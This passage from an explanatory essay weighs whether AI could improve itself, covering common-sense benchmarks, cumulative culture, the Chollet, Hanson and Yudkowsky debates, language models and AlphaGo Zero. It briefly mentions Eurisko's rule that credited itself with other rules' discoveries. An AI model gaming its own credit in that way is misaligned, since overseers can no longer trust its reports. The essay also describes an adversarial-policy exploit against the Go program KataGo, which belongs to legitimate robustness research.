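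The test has 213 written questions with six options each. Each model answers all of them five times and receives its average score, according to Epoch AI's *SimpleBench*. In 2024 the best model scored 41.7%, about half the human score of 83.7%. Tabbit's *SimpleBench* (2026), a page from a browser company, listed scores of 86.6% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and 86.5% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Pro.

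The human score comes from nine people who answered 25 questions each. With only 225 answers, chance could easily move the score by five points in either direction. The models have caught up with people on this test, but it is too early to say they have overtaken them.

The researcher François Chollet went further and designed a series of tests, ARC-AGI, that leave out language and outside knowledge. Chollet (2026) introduced the third version, ARC-AGI-3, which consists of unfamiliar games without instructions. Players must experiment to find out what each action does and what counts as winning. They need only very basic ideas, such as that objects continue to exist and can block one another. People can solve every game, but in March 2026 the leading AI systems all scored below 1%.

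The scoring made the gap look larger than it was. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains that the test compares how many actions a skilled person and a program take, then squares the ratio. A program that takes 100 actions to finish a level that took the person 10 scores 1% for that level. But the models also misunderstood the games. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the test, reviewed 160 recorded attempts in *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* and found that the models often understood what a single action did but had the wrong idea of the game as a whole.

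The gap closed within six months. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard set-up, where the model carries forward only the notes it writes. It scored 99.9% in a set-up that also keeps its hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long histories. With this help, Astra took fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 100% with the same kind of help.

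The choice of set-up mattered most when Astra used little reasoning. At its "low" setting, it scored 17.5% in the standard set-up and 98.0% in the other, on the same games. The model could learn how unfamiliar things work but kept losing track of its reasoning in the standard set-up, so someone who saw only the first score would have wrongly concluded that it could not learn them.

The second set-up kept the model's earlier reasoning. This is a general feature that contains no information about any game, and people who play the games also remember what they were thinking a minute ago. The result is therefore less open to the objection that the score came from the set-up rather than the model. That objection does apply to an earlier result, in which Claude Opus 4.6 used software that people had written for one particular game and scored 97.1% on that game but 0% on an unfamiliar one.

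ARC-AGI-3 tests only part of what common sense requires, because Chollet deliberately excluded everyday knowledge from it. Its games also have fixed rules and goals. ARC Prize points this out and does not regard a perfect score as proof of general intelligence.

### Pictures, video and robots

Models do much worse when they have to look at an ordinary scene. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) contains 522 questions about photographs and silent video clips. One question is whether a vehicle can fit between two parked cars, and another is why somebody stops running after a bus. Any attentive adult should be able to answer without special knowledge, but not just by zooming in. People and models answered in their own words, and an answer counted as correct only if it contained every essential point.

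Twenty people got 93.1% right, while GPT-6 Astra, the best of 25 models, got 53.6%. By late October, Google's Gemini 4 Argon had passed it with 55.4%, according to Scale Labs' public ranking. Astra's score fell to 6.6% when the researchers withheld the pictures, so few of the questions can be answered by guessing from the wording.

The human score is high partly because of how the researchers chose the questions. They kept a question only if every reviewer agreed on the answer, and only 522 of 3,466 drafts remained. People misread many ambiguous scenes in ordinary life, so the gap might be smaller in a random sample of everyday scenes. But this selection is unlikely to account for nearly forty points.

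Guo and colleagues also sorted 8,573 wrong answers by cause. In 53% of them, the model had misjudged something visible, such as how big an object was or which way a person was facing. In another 41%, it had missed what the scene implied but did not show, such as a motive or something behind an obstacle. Faulty reasoning from correct observations explained only 5%.

In questions about whether an action was feasible, 62% of the failures came from misjudging size or fit. The models can use the fact that a large object won't go into a small space when they read about it, as in the trophy and suitcase example, but they often can't tell how large a space is from a photograph. More hand-written rules like those in Cyc would not help them judge this.

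Tools helped the models somewhat. On 388 of the questions, Claude Fable 5.1 improved from 41.2% to 57.7% when it could take dozens of steps to inspect the material, and the best combination of model and tools reached 59.3%. A second look often recovered a detail the model had missed, but it hardly affected errors about depth. Across four combinations of models and tools, the models mistook objects that overlapped in the picture for objects lined up in space 102 times before using the tools and 101 times after.

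Results were similar on *TriPhysBench* (2026), a test of physics questions about videos, where the best of six models averaged 0.50 out of 1. The questions require knowledge of physics as well as observation, so they are a weaker test of common sense than the questions about buses and parked cars.

A robot must also act on what it sees. *Butter-Bench* (2025) tested how well language models could control a household robot that had to help deliver butter. The best model at the time scored 40%, compared with 95% for people. In *Where Autonomy Works*, Rivière and Denain reviewed the wider field early in 2026. In warehouses, where a company can arrange everything around the machine, robots picked up and moved varied objects with more than 99% reliability. In homes, only laundry folding and tidying were close to practical use. No robot could assemble unfamiliar furniture, and one company's robots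 succeeded about half the time on a set of difficult tasks that included turning a key.

Rivière and Denain think the main obstacle is that robots seldom carry a skill over to new objects and places without further training. This is close to what people mean when they say machines lack common sense. But robots also have crude hands and little sense of touch, so they can fail for the same reason a person in thick mittens would struggle with a key. Failing a household task is therefore weaker evidence that a machine lacks common sense than giving a wrong answer about a photograph.

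### Do the failures show that something is missing?

The psychologist Gary Marcus, one of the best-known critics of current AI, has argued for years that it lacks common sense. He co-wrote the paper on Winograd's sentences, which makes a strong case for this view. A person who understands that an object won't go into a container smaller than itself can use that fact when reading about a trophy, packing a van, programming a robot or even fitting an article into a word limit. If a machine can use it only for pronouns, it has learned something much narrower. Kocijan and colleagues add that the systems made large errors so often that people could not rely on them without a great deal of help.

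Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, gives reasons to expect such gaps in *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021). She argues that researchers repeatedly make overconfident predictions, partly because they commit Dreyfus's first-step fallacy. They also assume that what is easy for people will be easy for machines, but seeing and moving feel easy because evolution has made them automatic, which hides their complexity from us. The names of tests also mislead researchers, since a program that does well on a "reading comprehension" test has not necessarily comprehended anything as a human reader would. Mitchell also doubts the usual assumption in AI research that intelligence can be separated from having a body.

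The results of 2026 fit her point about easy and hard tasks well. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. The same model answers barely half of the questions about everyday pictures correctly. Her doubts about intelligence without a body have held up less well, at least for written reasoning, because models without bodies now match people on SimpleBench.

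Defenders of the models answer that scattered failures do not show that an ability is absent. People get about one SimpleBench question in six wrong, and nobody concludes that they lack common sense. Psychologists distinguish between having an ability and showing it on a given occasion, which also depends on memory, attention and the form of the question. Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 clearly illustrate the difference.

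This defense works well for written questions but less well for pictures, where the failures are not scattered. Guo and colleagues looked at questions that at least five models got wrong and found that typically 80% of those models had made the same kind of mistake, which is more agreement than random slips would produce. A shared weakness need not be permanent, and it is worse in some models than in others. On questions about what somebody could reach in a given space, Astra scored 22% at its highest setting and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 59%, even though Astra did better overall.

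An experiment could settle much of the disagreement. Researchers would pick some everyday facts and write new problems, unseen by the models' developers, that test each fact in a story, a photograph, a plan and a simulated robot task. Marcus's objection would fail if a model that used a fact correctly in one form nearly always used it correctly in the others, and its remaining errors varied from one attempt to the next. He would be right if the model kept failing at each new form until its developers trained it on that form.

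For the same reason, a model's score when a test first appears is more informative than its score a year later. Rapid gains on a famous test may mean that models have become more capable in general, or that developers have trained them for that test. The first scores on the picture questions favor the sceptics. If the leading models scored close to humans on the next unfamiliar test of this kind when it first appeared, that would be strong evidence against the sceptics' view.

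### Does a seed AI need common sense?

Even if the sceptics are right about pictures and robots, seed AI might not need the abilities the models lack. A seed AI has to improve AI systems, which mainly involves reading papers, writing programs, running experiments and interpreting the results.

A system can be good at such work and still have striking gaps. Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the software engineering tasks in one test listed by Scale Labs, but got only 30.5% of the picture questions right. In July 2026 OpenAI said its model GPT-5.6 Sol had carried out the later stages of training a smaller model, Luna, by itself. At the time, Sol scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. In *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, the newsletter writer Alberto wondered how a model that could train another model could fail at more than nine out of ten games that most people can win. The most likely explanation is that the two tasks require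 largely different skills, though the scoring and set-up also lowered the ARC-AGI-3 score.

AI research does require some common sense. A researcher has to notice when a result is too good to be true, or when a program meets a goal as written but not as intended. Eurisko could not do this, so Lenat had to catch the rule that credited itself with other rules' discoveries. But these judgments mostly concern text, code and numbers, where the models are strongest.

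The second premise of the accumulated-knowledge argument, that AI programs lack common sense, is too broad. The programs of 1985 did lack it, but current systems can do everyday reasoning in writing, though they still fail at much everyday reasoning about what a scene shows. This failing would matter a great deal for a machine meant to match people at everything, but it gives little reason to think that a machine could not begin to improve its own code.

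Reliability is a more serious problem for seed AI. If a program makes the right decision 99% of the time and nothing catches its mistakes, it has only about a 37% chance of getting through 100 decisions without one. Automatic tests catch many errors in code, but a test that reveals a whole line of research to be a waste of time is much harder to write. The best score Scale Labs listed on the Remote Labor Index, which tests AI agents on real paid remote work, was about 21%. Some failures may come from a lack of particular skills, but agents that can solve nearly every well-defined software problem still can't be left to do most real jobs on their own.

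## Must a machine repeat thousands of years of learning, or can it inherit the results?

The accumulated-knowledge argument also depends on its third premise, that reproducing human knowledge in a machine would take an effort comparable to the original one. The best support for this premise comes from research on children, apes and hunter-gatherers, which has found that people are surprisingly helpless without what earlier generations taught them, and that nobody could work out more than a small part of that knowledge alone.

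### Starving on a full stomach

In 1861 three explorers, Robert Burke, William Wills and John King, ran out of food at Cooper's Creek in the Australian interior. As the BBC's *How do people learn to cook a poisonous plant safely?* recounts, the local Yandruwandha people were living well there and gave them cakes made from nardoo, a fern that looks like clover. Burke then fell out with the Yandruwandha and drove them off by firing his pistol. The explorers found nardoo and baked their own cakes, which filled their stomachs, but they grew steadily weaker, and within a week Burke and Wills were dead.

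Nardoo contains an enzyme that destroys vitamin B1, which the body needs in order to use food. The Yandruwandha roasted the spores, ground them with water and exposed the cakes to ash, and each step removed some of the danger. King went back to them for help, and they kept him alive until a rescue party arrived months later.

Joseph Henrich, an evolutionary biologist at Harvard, argues that nobody works out such a recipe from beginning to end. Somebody stumbles on a step that seems to help, others copy it, and a later generation adds another. In one experiment, people placed weights on the spokes of a wheel to make it roll down a slope as fast as possible, and each passed their best design to the next. The later wheels were much faster, but the people who made them showed no sign of understanding why.

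Individual cleverness can be a handicap. Cassava roots give off cyanide, and South American peoples make them safe by scraping, grating and washing them, boiling the liquid, letting the solids stand for two days and then baking them. A clever cook who skipped a step might notice nothing wrong, but *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages* points out that amounts of cyanide too small to taste can do serious harm over time.

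This kind of growth, in which each generation learns from the last and adds to it, is called cumulative culture. The psychologist Michael Tomasello and his colleagues compared it to a ratchet, which turns forward but doesn't slip back. According to *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture*, people often inherit more in this way than any one generation could have produced. Researchers disagree about why it took off in humans and not in other apes. Tomasello attributed it to the human capacity to share and understand intentions, but de Saint-Laurent (2015) objects in *(No) Empathy for the Monkey?* that he underrated the social skills of the great apes.

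All this strongly supports the first premise, that human competence rests on knowledge built up over a very long time, but it counts against the third. A ratchet works only if learning something takes far less effort than discovering it. *It's not who you know* explains that social learning lets people acquire advances without rediscovering them. Burke and Wills starved within reach of people who knew the recipe, and a willing teacher would have saved them. Children acquire a working share of human culture this way in about twenty years. So the third premise depends on whether a machine can learn well enough from what people already know.

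### Chollet's argument from civilization

In 2017 François Chollet, who later designed the ARC-AGI tests, used similar facts about culture to argue against seed AI in his essay *The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion*. Yudkowsky answered the essay passage by passage in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017).

Chollet argues that solving problems takes a suitable body, an upbringing and a supply of challenges as well as a brain. Children who grow up without human company never develop normal abilities. A gifted person born 10,000 years ago would probably have spoken one language of fewer than 5,000 words and never learned to read. Most human problem-solving ability therefore lies outside the brain, in books, computers, mathematics and science. *The intelligence explosion revisited* (2018) similarly distinguishes an individual's intelligence from "techne",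 a broader ability to solve problems with aids such as technology.

No person has ever built a mind better than their own, Chollet argues, and if people manage it one day, it will be the work of billions of brains over thousands of years. He concludes that the resulting AI will be no more able to repeat the feat alone than any one of us. It will join in the work of civilization, which will go on improving AI at its own pace. Chollet adds that civilization has long been improving its own tools without an explosion. In his view, physics advanced about as much between 1950 and 2000 as in the fifty years before.

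Yudkowsky's simplest reply is that chimpanzees depend on their surroundings too, and even the cleverest of them don't build rockets, but that doesn't mean humans can't reach the moon. He also pointed out that Chollet has to assume no single agent can get much further on a problem than civilization has got by working hard on it. Programs had already gone much further than human civilization in chess and Go. Garry Kasparov had even won a chess game against thousands of people who planned their moves together online, so human brains don't combine very efficiently. Yudkowsky asked why designing AI should be different.

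A Go program can play itself millions of times and learn at once who won, whereas an AI researcher often has to wait for a slow and expensive experiment. This is one plausible reason to expect slower discovery in AI research than in Go, but it doesn't show that a machine would have to rediscover what people already know.

Chollet also relied on the "no free lunch" theorem, which says that no method of solving problems beats chance when one averages over all possible problems. He took it to mean that every intelligence is specialized, and that people are good at being human much as an octopus is good at being an octopus. Yudkowsky answered with a coin of unknown bias. After M heads and N tails, a rule due to Laplace puts the chance of heads on the next toss at

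(M + 1) / (M + N + 2).

Laplace's rule puts the probability of heads at 1/2 before any tosses and at 5/6 after four heads and no tails. A rule that always predicts heads with 73% confidence will do better if the coin lands heads 73% of the time, but Laplace's rule nearly matches it within a couple of hundred tosses and also works for every other bias. If all sequences of heads and tails are equally likely, neither rule beats guessing, as the theorem requires. The real world has far more patterns than that, so a method that can learn many kinds of pattern is more general in any practical sense.

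Chollet is right that people owe most of their abilities to culture, but his conclusion follows only if culture has to stay outside the machine. One person can hold only a tiny part of it and must look up the rest or ask somebody. Yudkowsky pointed out that every newborn also has to start from scratch, because parents can't copy what they know into a child. On Chollet's own account, a machine that had absorbed a large part of the written record would contain much of what makes people capable.

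### Hanson's case for content

Robin Hanson arrived at a related doubt through economics. He and Yudkowsky argued about it on a blog in late 2008 and in person in 2011, and *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints both exchanges. "Foom" is slang for a very fast rise in an AI's abilities. They disagreed about whether a mind gets its power mostly from its architecture (its basic design) or from its content (the mass of facts, routines and strategies in it).

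Hanson thought it was mostly content, and he compared a mind to New York. Planners could easily find faults in the city's layout, but few people would move to a better-planned city in the desert. New York is valuable because of all the particular things people do there, and it can grow because it is already large. Hanson, who had spent nine years as an AI researcher, also recalled that when older people in the field saw a new architecture, they tended to remember something very like it under another name.

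Hanson's example was Douglas Engelbart, whose team built computer tools partly to help them build better ones. In 1968 they demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, long before most people had any of them. Few groups have had a better chance to improve themselves rapidly, but Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Hanson concluded that good tools need not only a few key insights but also thousands of small ones, which usually come from a large community of makers and users.

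This explains Hanson's sympathy for Cyc, Lenat's project to write down common sense by hand. Lenat thought his program Eurisko had stopped improving because it knew too little. Hanson found this plausible and told Yudkowsky, who admired Eurisko, to take it seriously. Yudkowsky called most of what Cyc contained fake knowledge. He argued that if somebody replaced all the English names in it with random strings, only some simple mathematics would be left. Lenat had made much the same complaint about expert systems. Hanson replied that replacing every word a person speaks or hears would also ruin that person's ability to converse.

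Hanson did not think that a machine must repeat human history. He said that a machine in a basement would stay far behind humanity unless it could inherit what people already have, which he expected machines to do. Programmers would move human skills into software bit by bit, or engineers would scan whole brains and run them as programs. He doubted only that one small project could overtake the rest of the world while everyone else was sharing improvements. He thought this unlikely, though likely enough that somebody should work on it. His is a good argument against a sudden explosion in one place, but it supports the third premise very little.

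### Improving the improver

Yudkowsky's main answer was that human history is the wrong comparison because it is a case of weak self-improvement, in which gains accumulate in the content but don't change the improver. Culture grew while brains stayed much the same. In *Levels of Organization*, Yudkowsky finds the same pattern in the evolution of human ancestors, where natural selection improved genes but the process of selection stayed the same.

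In strong self-improvement, some of the gains go back into the improver. Yudkowsky explained how in 2008 by dividing the work of any mind into levels:

- The lowest is a particular task, such as building a bridge.
- The next is knowledge, such as how gravity works.
- Above that is knowledge about how to get knowledge, such as the scientific method.
- Then comes the machinery that does the thinking, which in people is the brain.
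- The highest is whatever designed that machinery, which for people was natural selection.

People can work on the first three levels but can barely change the last two. Suppose somebody asks an AI to invent a better way of storing and retrieving memories. This looks like an ordinary programming task, such as writing a chess program. If the AI's own memory uses the old method, the AI can switch to the new one and start its next task with a better memory, so redesigning the mind has become one of the tasks on the lowest level.

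Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, makes the same contrast in terms of investment. People gained a great deal from farming, science and computers, but they couldn't reinvest those gains in bigger brains or faster neurons. An AI could reinvest its gains in the equivalents of both, so he expected its growth to be far steeper than humanity's. He had been more cautious in 2002, when he warned that a seed AI starts out much weaker than a human brain and that nobody could count on its early progress even keeping pace with culture.

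Yudkowsky also used his figure of 750 megabytes of DNA to argue that the improver itself need not be very complicated. The figure comes from the human genome's roughly three billion letters, at two bits each. In the 2011 debate he added that at least 90% of the genome is probably junk and that the rest has to build the whole body, so the brain's design must be simpler than Windows Vista. He guessed that building an AI would take about ten more major insights, and certainly not a thousand.

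At 750 megabytes, the human genome is too small to hold much of what humanity knows, so people aren't born with most of that knowledge. But a short design can still be very hard to find, as a twenty-character password is, and evolution took hundreds of millions of years to get from the first brains to the human brain. The genome also produces a capable adult only if other people raise the child. Its size therefore limits how large the plan for a learner has to be, but not how long it takes to find that plan or how much the learner must then be taught.

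Yudkowsky again used chimpanzees as evidence that architecture matters. They share about 95% of human DNA and have almost exactly the same brain areas as humans, and the two lines separated only about five million years ago. Yet there is no branch of science in which chimpanzees outperform humans because they know more about the subject. Hanson suspected that the decisive change in humans was the ability to pass on culture, and he asked how many more changes of that size were left to find. If there are none, a machine that learned from people would catch up with them and then advance at roughly their pace, apart from the advantage of faster hardware, whereas if there are several, it might move well ahead of them.

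Yudkowsky's reply shows that human history is a poor guide to how a seed AI would develop, but the AI might still do no better than humanity did. To show that it would do better, he has to assume that it could keep finding improvements to its own design after the easy ones ran out, and that progress has been slow mainly because thinking is slow. At a million times human speed, the 2,400 years since Socrates would pass in about 21 hours (in the debate he said eight), but an experiment that takes a week would still take a week. He made some allowance for this in 2017, when he guessed that speeding up AI researchers' brains a thousandfold might speed up their progress only fiftyfold.

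Finally, the AI needs a way to learn what people already know. In 2011 Yudkowsky supposed that it would take in the contents of the internet very quickly, because it could understand them on its own. At the time, nobody knew how to build a program that could understand text this way.

### What language models changed

Nick Szabo, a computer scientist best known for proposing "smart contracts", thought this a serious obstacle. In a 2011 blog post, he granted that one can feed Wikipedia to a computer, but wrote that almost all such data is nearly meaningless to it. He compared the computer to Helen Keller, the deaf and blind writer, if she had also lacked most of her sense of touch. In 2008, in the comments below his post on Cyc, Hanson had argued that AIs able to use Cyc should be feasible well before AIs able to use ordinary writing, since Cyc's statements were easier to parse. One reader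 wondered whether an AI might ignore Cyc and go straight to Wikipedia, Google Books and the open web.

Language models inherit some of the results of human learning by training on what people have written. In 2024, for example, Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words, in a matter of months. A person reading 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would need roughly 250,000 years to read that much. The models keep whatever helps them predict the text, including facts, styles of argument, programming habits and many mistakes, but they don't store most of the text word for word. Once a company has trained a model, it can make as many copies as it wants, while people have to teach each child from the beginning.

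Like Lenat, Szabo was right about the software of his day but wrong to expect the limitation to last. The third premise fails for the same reason. Humanity took thousands of years to produce the knowledge in those texts, but transferring a large part of it to a machine took several decades of research and then a few months of computing for each new model.

Neither side of the 2008 debate foresaw this very well. Yudkowsky was right that machines would get their content from the internet and that the basic design could be short. A programmer can write a simple language model in a few hundred lines of code. Hanson was right that content matters enormously, since models of much the same design became far more capable when companies trained them on more text with more computing power. He was also right that progress would come from many organizations borrowing from one another, not from a single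 team in a basement.

The models are slow learners by human standards. A child hears perhaps 100 million words by the age of thirteen, about a hundred-thousandth of the amount Llama 3 was trained on. Machines can learn this way only because people have already written so much, so the long history of human thought was necessary, but machines don't have to repeat it.

### Do the models only pass culture on?

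Some psychologists accept that language models carry culture but doubt that they can add to it. In *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation*, Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik (2023) describe the models as efficient imitators. The cultural ratchet also needs people who discover new things that work. Yiu and colleagues think such discovery requires a learner who acts on the world, sees what happens and looks for the causes, as small children do.

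In one of their experiments, people and AI models had to choose an object for drawing a circle without a compass. The options were a ruler, which people associate with compasses; a teapot, which has a round base to trace; and a stove, which is no use. On a set of such problems, children aged three to seven chose the useful object about 85% of the time and adults about 96%. OpenAI's GPT-4, the best of five models, scored 76%, and an older OpenAI model scored 9%. When asked only which objects belong together, GPT-4 did nearly as well as people.

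Yiu and colleagues also discuss experiments with a box that lights up when somebody puts the right objects on it. The player has to find out which objects work and whether the box needs one or two of them at a time. Young children can work this out by trying different combinations. Language models given descriptions of such trials did much worse.

These results show a weakness in the models of early 2023, but they are poor evidence that the weakness is permanent. OpenAI's previous model had scored 59% and GPT-4 came within ten points of the children, so the gap was closing fast among models that all learned from text. AI systems have since proved theorems that nobody had proved before, which they couldn't have done by transmission alone.

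The line between copying and inventing is also less sharp than the objection suggests. People in the wheel experiment mostly copied, changed something small and passed on the version that rolled fastest. *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages* notes that even paper clips and dinner forks went through a series of worse versions first. If most innovation is like this, a machine that copies well can contribute without being a genius, as long as it can vary what it has learned and reliably tell which variations are better.

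Farrell, Gopnik, Shalizi and colleagues make a broader claim in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (*Science*, 2025), that it is a mistake to regard these models as intelligent agents at all. Writing, print, markets and bureaucracies all let people use information that others have gathered, often by condensing it, as a price condenses what thousands of buyers and sellers know. On this view a language model is another such technology, and asking when it will become more intelligent than people is rather like asking the same about a library.

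The comparison to a library fits a chatbot that summarizes tax law. It fits less well for an AI agent that writes a program, runs it, reads the error message and tries again, because a library never tests anything. Such an agent gets some of the contact with the world that Yiu and colleagues found missing, at least when its work is done on a computer, as most AI research is.

Even if Farrell and colleagues are entirely right, their view doesn't support the third premise, because a technology that passes on what millions of people have written to anyone who asks makes it very easy to inherit. Their objection applies to what happens afterward, because a seed AI that could only transmit culture would stop improving once it had applied everything people know about building AI.

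### What nobody wrote down

Text doesn't contain everything people know, partly because people can't fully describe some of their skills. In *The TEA Set*, the sociologist Harry Collins (1974) studied laboratories trying to build a new type of gas laser. He found no team that had succeeded using published descriptions alone. The successful teams had been in contact with someone who already had a working laser, and even they didn't always know which details mattered. Much the same is true of surgery and repairing old engines.

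Failed experiments are missing for a different reason. Researchers seldom bother to report them. Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits (2014), in *Publication Bias in the Social Sciences*, followed 221 studies from one research program. Researchers had written up nearly all of the studies with strong results, but only about a third of those that found nothing. A machine that learned only from published papers would overestimate how often ideas work, and it might spend a long time on ideas that many people had already tried and dropped without publishing.

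Both gaps are probably smaller for a seed AI than for a robot surgeon. Programs are already text, and so are most records of failed attempts to train a model. Outsiders rarely see these records, but an AI company can let its own models read them. The hardest thing to pass on may be researchers' judgment about which odd result deserves a second look, or which promising idea will fail at a larger scale. Young researchers learn this by working for years beside people who have it. An AI might learn some of it from old records, but it would have to run its own experiments to learn the rest.

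## Can a machine find in days or months what took people centuries?

A machine that inherits human knowledge must still make its own discoveries to go beyond it. Several systems have done this remarkably fast. The best-known started with almost no human knowledge of its subject, while the most recent started with nearly everything people had written about theirs.

### AlphaGo Zero

People have played the board game Go for well over two thousand years. Two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and each tries to surround more territory. The game has about 10¹⁷⁰ legal positions, far too many for any computer to check. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from the London company DeepMind, beat the champion Lee Sedol four games to one. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), AlphaGo had first learned from 30 million positions reached by human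 experts and then improved by playing against itself.

A year later DeepMind left out the human games. Silver and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge*, described a new version, AlphaGo Zero, which began by playing at random. Its neural network takes in a position and produces two things: a probability for each possible move, which says how promising the move looks, and an estimate of who will win. The network improved through a repeated loop:

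1. The program plays against itself. Before each move it runs a search of 1,600 simulations, each of which follows a promising line of play a little further and asks the network to judge the position at the end.
2. The search turns these judgments into a new set of probabilities for the moves, which is usually better than the network's first guess.
3. When the game ends, the rules determine the winner, and the program records +1 or −1 for every position in it.
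4. Training adjusts the network so that its guesses come closer to the search's probabilities and its estimates come closer to the actual results.
5. The new network plays the best earlier one, and if it wins at least 55% of the games, it takes over the self-play.

The fourth step reduces a single quantity, apart from a small term that keeps the network's numbers from growing too large:

(z − v)² − π · log p

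Here z is the actual result and v is the network's estimate of it, while π is the search's move probabilities and p is the network's. The first part is large when the network's prediction of the winner is wrong, and the second is large when the network gives low probability to moves the search rated highly. Because the search looks ahead, it can correct the network, and the corrected network then improves the next search.

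The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) recounts that AlphaGo Zero took 36 hours to surpass the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee. After three days and 4.9 million games, it beat that version 100 to 0. Silver and colleagues then trained a larger network for 40 days on 29 million games. It won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, the program that had defeated the world's top player, Ke Jie.

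During training, AlphaGo Zero rediscovered many joseki, the standard corner sequences that Go players study, and later dropped some of them in favor of variations that people had not used. Human beginners learn very early about ladders, in which one player chases a group of stones diagonally across the board, but AlphaGo Zero learned them only late in its training.

Silver and colleagues wrote that people had gathered their knowledge of Go from millions of games over thousands of years, and that the program rediscovered much of it in a few days and added new strategies. Smithsonian Magazine's *Latest AI Teaches Itself to Play Go With No Human Help* quotes David Silver making the stronger claim that the program had understood all of that knowledge.

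A Go program that learned by self-play can play far better than any person in normal games and still lack something that ordinary players know. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent to exploit weaknesses in KataGo, a strong program of this kind, and it won more than 97% of its games. The opponent let KataGo form a ring of stones and then surrounded the ring. KataGo failed to notice the danger, which amateur players can see. One amateur learned the trick and beat a top program in 14 games out of 15.

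The comparison in years also makes the machine look better than it should, because it leaves out how much practice AlphaGo Zero needed. A professional who played three games a day for fifty years would finish about 55,000, so AlphaGo Zero's 4.9 million games amount to roughly ninety such careers. If a game lasts about 200 moves, the search ran well over a trillion simulations in those three days. AlphaGo Zero could fit in this much practice because a computer can play a game of Go very quickly.

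### What DeepMind supplied

AlphaGo Zero started with knowledge and methods that people had already developed. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) lists what the program received: the position and its recent history, the rules, a way to score a finished game, and the fact that rotating or reflecting the board doesn't change a position's value. Its search method came from earlier Go programs, and its network design came from image recognition research.

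Gary Marcus therefore denied that the program was a blank slate. *Leveling the Playing Field* (2019) reports that he regarded it as a hybrid of what it learned and what its designers already knew, and that he pointed out it could not cope with variations of the game without more training. Marcus is right, but almost all the knowledge the designers supplied was about how to search and learn, and hardly any was about how to play Go well, which players had taken thousands of years to work out. In this one field, a few decades of AI research did replace most of the accumulated knowledge.

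The designers may not have needed the search. Liu and Wang (2026), in *Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay*, trained a program called QZero without search. It also began without human games, and after five months on only seven graphics processors it played about as well as the original AlphaGo.

Yudkowsky saw AlphaGo Zero as evidence for his side of the debate with Hanson over design and content, because a simple design had made the whole human literature on Go unnecessary. Hanson thought success at one narrow task was little evidence about systems that must do many different things. AlphaGo Zero doesn't really support the stronger half of Yudkowsky's case, because the program never changed its own method of learning. As its play improved, it had better games to learn from, but people had fixed this loop in advance. In Yudkowsky's terms, this was weak self-improvement,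 though it was far faster than anything human culture has managed.

### AlphaZero and the grandmasters

DeepMind soon applied nearly the same method to chess and to shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. The new program, AlphaZero, always used its latest network instead of first testing it against an older one. In chess it passed Stockfish, then one of the strongest programs, after four hours of training on thousands of specialized chips. Volunteers had spent years improving Stockfish, much of that time adjusting hand-written rules about what makes a position good. In a 1,000-game match against Stockfish, AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew the rest.

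If such a program has found something new, people should be able to learn it. Schut, Tomašev, McGrath and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*. They searched AlphaZero's network for patterns of activity that distinguished the line of play it chose from lines it considered and rejected. They kept a pattern only if a second network improved after training on positions that showed it and the pattern did not resemble what they found in human games. They treated each remaining pattern as a concept and collected chess positions in which it mattered.

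Four leading grandmasters first tried to find the best moves in some of these positions. They then studied AlphaZero's choices, some of which gave up material or ignored well-known principles for a distant advantage. Finally, they worked on new positions that used the same concepts, and all four did better than in the first round.

The study had only four players and no comparison group, so practice with unusual puzzles may account for some of the improvement. It still gives good reason to think that some of the program's discoveries are ideas people can use, not just feats of calculation. The program was trained without the chess theory that players had developed over centuries, and it was now adding to that theory.

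### Rules, a simulator and a winner

Go and chess suit this method unusually well. Their rules are exact, so a program can simulate the game perfectly and try a terrible idea a thousand times without doing any harm. Every game also ends in an indisputable result.

AlphaGo Zero could learn from losing games that an opening it favored was bad. Lenat's program AM, which rediscovered the primes and Goldbach's conjecture, had no such result to learn from, because it relied only on its rules of thumb to choose which ideas were worth pursuing.

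People can relax some of these conditions. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes MuZero, a successor that plans without a built-in copy of the rules by learning to predict the consequences of its moves. But MuZero still learned from millions of real games, each with a definite final score. Most human knowledge grew in fields where nobody can play millions of rounds, such as history and surgery, so a method that depends on them would be of little use there.

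### Language models that stop in 1913

Language models might discover things differently, by combining what people have already written. Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind, has suggested training a model only on text from before 1911 to test whether it can arrive at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. The test is appealing because we know the answer and know that somebody could find it with the knowledge of the time.

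Researchers have begun to build the models that such a test would need. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) presents TypewriterLM, which was trained on historical text, and examines whether it and similar models contain information about later events. The researchers measure how well each model predicts short descriptions and years for 2,344 events from between 1700 and 2025. A model trained on nothing written after 1913 should predict later events less well. They also ask the models a question about each event. A correct answer about an event after the cutoff suggests that later text has leaked into the training data.

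The models mostly passed, with predictions that grew worse around their cutoff dates and stayed worse afterward. But *A Language Model from 1913* concedes that this does not rule out a leak. Even a right answer about an event in 1850 might come from a modern account filed under the wrong date. The test also favors events that are well known today, because a modern language model chose the events and scored the answers.

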